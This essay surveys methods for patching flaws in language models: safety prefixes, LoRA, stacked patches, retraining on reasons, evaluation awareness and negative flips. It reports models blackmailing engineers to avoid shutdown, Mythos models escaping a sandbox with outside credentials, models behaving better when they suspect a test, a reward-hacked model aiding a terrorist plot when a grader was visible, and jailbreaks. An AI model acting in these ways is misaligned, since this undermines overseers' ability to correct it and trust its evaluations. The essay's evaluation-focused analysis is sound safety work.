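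To test the prefix on harmful requests, Arif and colleagues first trained three models to be too compliant, so that they answered roughly 70% of 320 such requests. The prefix cut this to zero on all three models. It also cut the success rate of three kinds of jailbreak from 100% to zero. These attacks were light, though, as the strongest had only five tries at each request, whereas Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1 allowed 400 calls. The paper also doesn't report how often the patched models refused harmless requests, which matters because a model that refused everything would also score zero.

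### What a prefix costs

Training the prefix for Llama-2 took 1.7 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is an hour of work by one graphics processor) and 1,079 examples, compared with about 96 GPU-hours and 24,576 examples to make the safer version by ordinary retraining. The prefix takes up 4.7 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the whole model, and slows the model's answers by about 2.5%.

The comparison leaves out the GPU time needed to make the safer model. If none exists, a developer has to spend the 96 GPU-hours making one, and could then release that model instead of a patch. Prefixes save the most compute when one safe model can teach many others, which Arif and colleagues found is possible even across model families. Llama-2 failed less often when it learned from Llama-3 (5.0%) than from its own safer version (18.3%). With one teacher, patching ten models of this size would take about 96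 + (10 × 1.7) = 113 GPU-hours, compared with 960 for retraining all ten.

The main alternative to the prefix is LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights inside the model. It reduced toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the prefix, but slowed the model by 24%. A developer can avoid that slowdown by merging the extra weights into the original ones, but the change is then harder to remove.

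All of these models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. Nobody has shown that a prefix can correct a much larger model that carries out long tasks, where the flaw may appear thousands of words after the prefix.

### When one patch undoes another

A developer rarely has only one flaw to patch, so Arif and colleagues trained a single prefix on Llama-2 for toxicity, then trained it further for gender bias, then for harmful requests. They used a stricter toxicity test in this experiment, with 25 continuations for each opening, so the figures are not comparable with those above.

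| Problems the prefix has learned so far | Openings that produced toxic text |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Toxicity | 43% |
| Toxicity, then bias | 58% |
| Toxicity, then bias, then harmful requests | 85% |

By the end, the model handled 94% of harmful requests safely but had lost most of the first repair. In the two-problem test, mixing old toxicity examples into the later training barely changed toxicity. Adding a separate prefix for each problem did worse (93% toxic after three prefixes), and averaging the numbers in three finished prefixes barely helped with any of the problems.

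These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that simple concatenation can combine specialist patches. They suggest that a learned prefix is a reasonable interim mitigation for one urgent flaw but a poor way to accumulate repairs. Smith's rule would also give the wrong order here because it treats each repair as permanent. A team that fixed toxicity first because it was quick would have to fix it again. A team limited to a single prefix should probably fix the most serious flaw last, provided an interim measure covers it until then.

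Filters are less vulnerable to this problem because classifiers for different subjects can run side by side without sharing any parameters. They can still weaken other defences, as Fable's cybersecurity filter weakened the defence against prompt injection.

### Retraining on test cases or on reasons

Retraining is the only one of these fixes that might correct a general tendency, so that the model behaves well in situations nobody listed. Whether it does depends on what the developer trains the model on.

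Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes how the company put models from many developers into fictional dilemmas. Some of them, including Claude 4 models, blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The obvious fix is to write many similar dilemmas in which the model refuses to blackmail anyone, and train it on those.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this on older Claude models. Scores on the dilemma test improved, but the models did no better on separate audits of their behaviour, apparently because they had learned only what to do in that kind of story.

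The researchers then trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This training looks much less like the dilemma test, because the person makes the decision and the model only helps them think it through. Yet the model's own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

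A developer choosing between fixes can learn as much from the failed repair as from the successful one. A test score is much weaker evidence when the training data resembles the test, and this resemblance may also have inflated OpenAI's automated mental-health scores. A team can guard against this problem by setting aside a second test of a different kind and keeping anything similar out of the training data.

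In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) examined why the same training can generalise in different ways. They first trained models on documents discussing a model spec, which is a developer's written account of how a model should behave, and then gave them the usual training in good behaviour. Two models given identical training in this second stage could adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed.

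In a hypothetical case, two assistants both learn to ask before deleting files. One has read that assistants should leave decisions to the user, and the other that assistants should be careful with anything irreversible. When a user orders each of them to send an angry email at once, the first sends it and the second checks with the user, because they learned the same rule about files for different reasons.

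Li and colleagues used the method to substantially reduce the kind of misbehaviour seen in the fictional dilemmas. But the new step comes before the usual training in good behaviour, so a developer applying it to a finished model would have to repeat that later training. The method is therefore better suited to developing the next model than to urgently repairing the current one.

### How far does alignment training spread?

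Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was less encouraged. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious training stayed narrow, and had to look for kinds that didn't. But their best result comes from one test with older models, while Lindsey was describing general experience. A developer estimating the benefit of a retraining project should probably start from Lindsey's view and raise the estimate only if audits support it.

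Bad behaviour spreads just as unpredictably. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts two experiments. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. In August 2026 Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst of the company's training tasks, those that reward cheating. This version cheated at graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model when a user asked for help with a terrorist plot. It helped with such requests only if the prompt said its answer would be graded and the model could see the grader.

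A model with a serious flaw would therefore have passed an audit that had no visible grader. A clean audit after retraining is good evidence about how the model behaves in situations like those in the audit, so developers should vary those situations as much as they can and include some that look like exams.

### Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2

The largest published improvement of this kind came from a change of model. Anthropic ran its Mythos models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

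| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 21% |
| Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | 3.1% |

That is a fall from about 700 scenarios to about 56, far too large to be chance. The cause is much harder to identify. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes better coding, reasoning and vision, clearer communication and faster output. Opus 5.5, a different model, scored 3.3%, which suggests that Anthropic changed something in the training that the two models share. An outsider can't tell what it was, how long it took or whether another developer could copy it. To isolate the cause, Anthropic would have to train otherwise identical models with and without each change, which is expensive at this scale.

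The model may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that, in a separate set of audits, awareness of being tested affected a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. It adds that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

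Suppose Mythos 5.2 never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and it suspected one in 43% of the sandbox scenarios. Its overall misbehaviour rate of 3.1% would then mean a rate of 5.4% (3.1 ÷ 0.57) in the other 57%, which is still a large improvement on 39%. But if it suspected a test in 95% of the scenarios, the rate in the rest would be 62%, and the improvement might not be real. The 43% figure may be too low here, because the sandbox scenarios were artificial and probably aroused more suspicion than the average audit.

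Models that suspect they are being tested can also behave worse than they would in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how a test will judge them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it gave the wrong rate. By the same reasoning, Mythos 5.2 is probably safer than Mythos 5 in this respect, but 3.1% is a poor estimate of how often it would misbehave in real use.

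Anthropic called the results of its standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1 "mixed" compared with Mythos 5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi noticed that the next version scored worse on some measures of harmlessness, but wasn't worried because most scores were still very high and the grading rules may sometimes have wrongly marked the model down.

### Negative flips

An average can also hide regressions within a single test. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan and colleagues (2021) studied cases that an old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong, which they called negative flips. They studied image-recognition models, but the idea applies to any update.

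Suppose a developer tests two versions of a chatbot on the same 1,000 requests:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

The old version gets 900 of 1,000 requests right and the new one 930, an improvement of 3 percentage points. But 30 requests that used to work now fail, so the negative flip rate is also 3%. The change in the average is always the share of requests fixed minus the share broken, here 6% minus 3%. Fixing 30 requests and breaking none would give the same improvement.

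The new version may even be less safe. If each of the 60 fixed requests had produced a rude reply (1 unit of harm), and each of the 30 broken ones now produces dangerous medical advice (10 units), the update removes 60 units of harm and adds 300.

Published averages are therefore a poor guide to how many answers flipped from right to wrong. Llama-3's exam score fell by only 0.1 points, from 66.0% to 65.9%, when Arif and colleagues added their prefix. The negative flip rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 34.1%, since the patched model got 34.1% of the questions wrong and the original might have got all of those right. Scores for individual subjects can narrow the range. Aya-23's score on computer security fell from 66% to 52% with its prefix, so at least 14% of the questions in that subject flipped.

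Direct measurements for language models are still uncommon. The 2026 study of programs that judge search results provides some, and they support using small patches when customers depend on the existing behaviour.

Language models' answers vary from run to run, a complication Yan and colleagues didn't have to deal with. If a model gets every question right 90% of the time and a developer compares two runs of it, 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the questions will look like negative flips although the model hasn't changed. A developer should therefore either run the old version twice to measure this rate and count only the flips in excess of it, or ask each question many times.

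Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips by training the new model to stay close to the old one on examples the old one got right. A developer can do something similar by keeping a fixed set of cases from past repairs and running every new version through it. OpenAI does this with known failures, such as agents that bypass an explicit refusal or take destructive actions. It warns that newer models may recognize a test as artificial when earlier ones did not, so the set needs regular updates.
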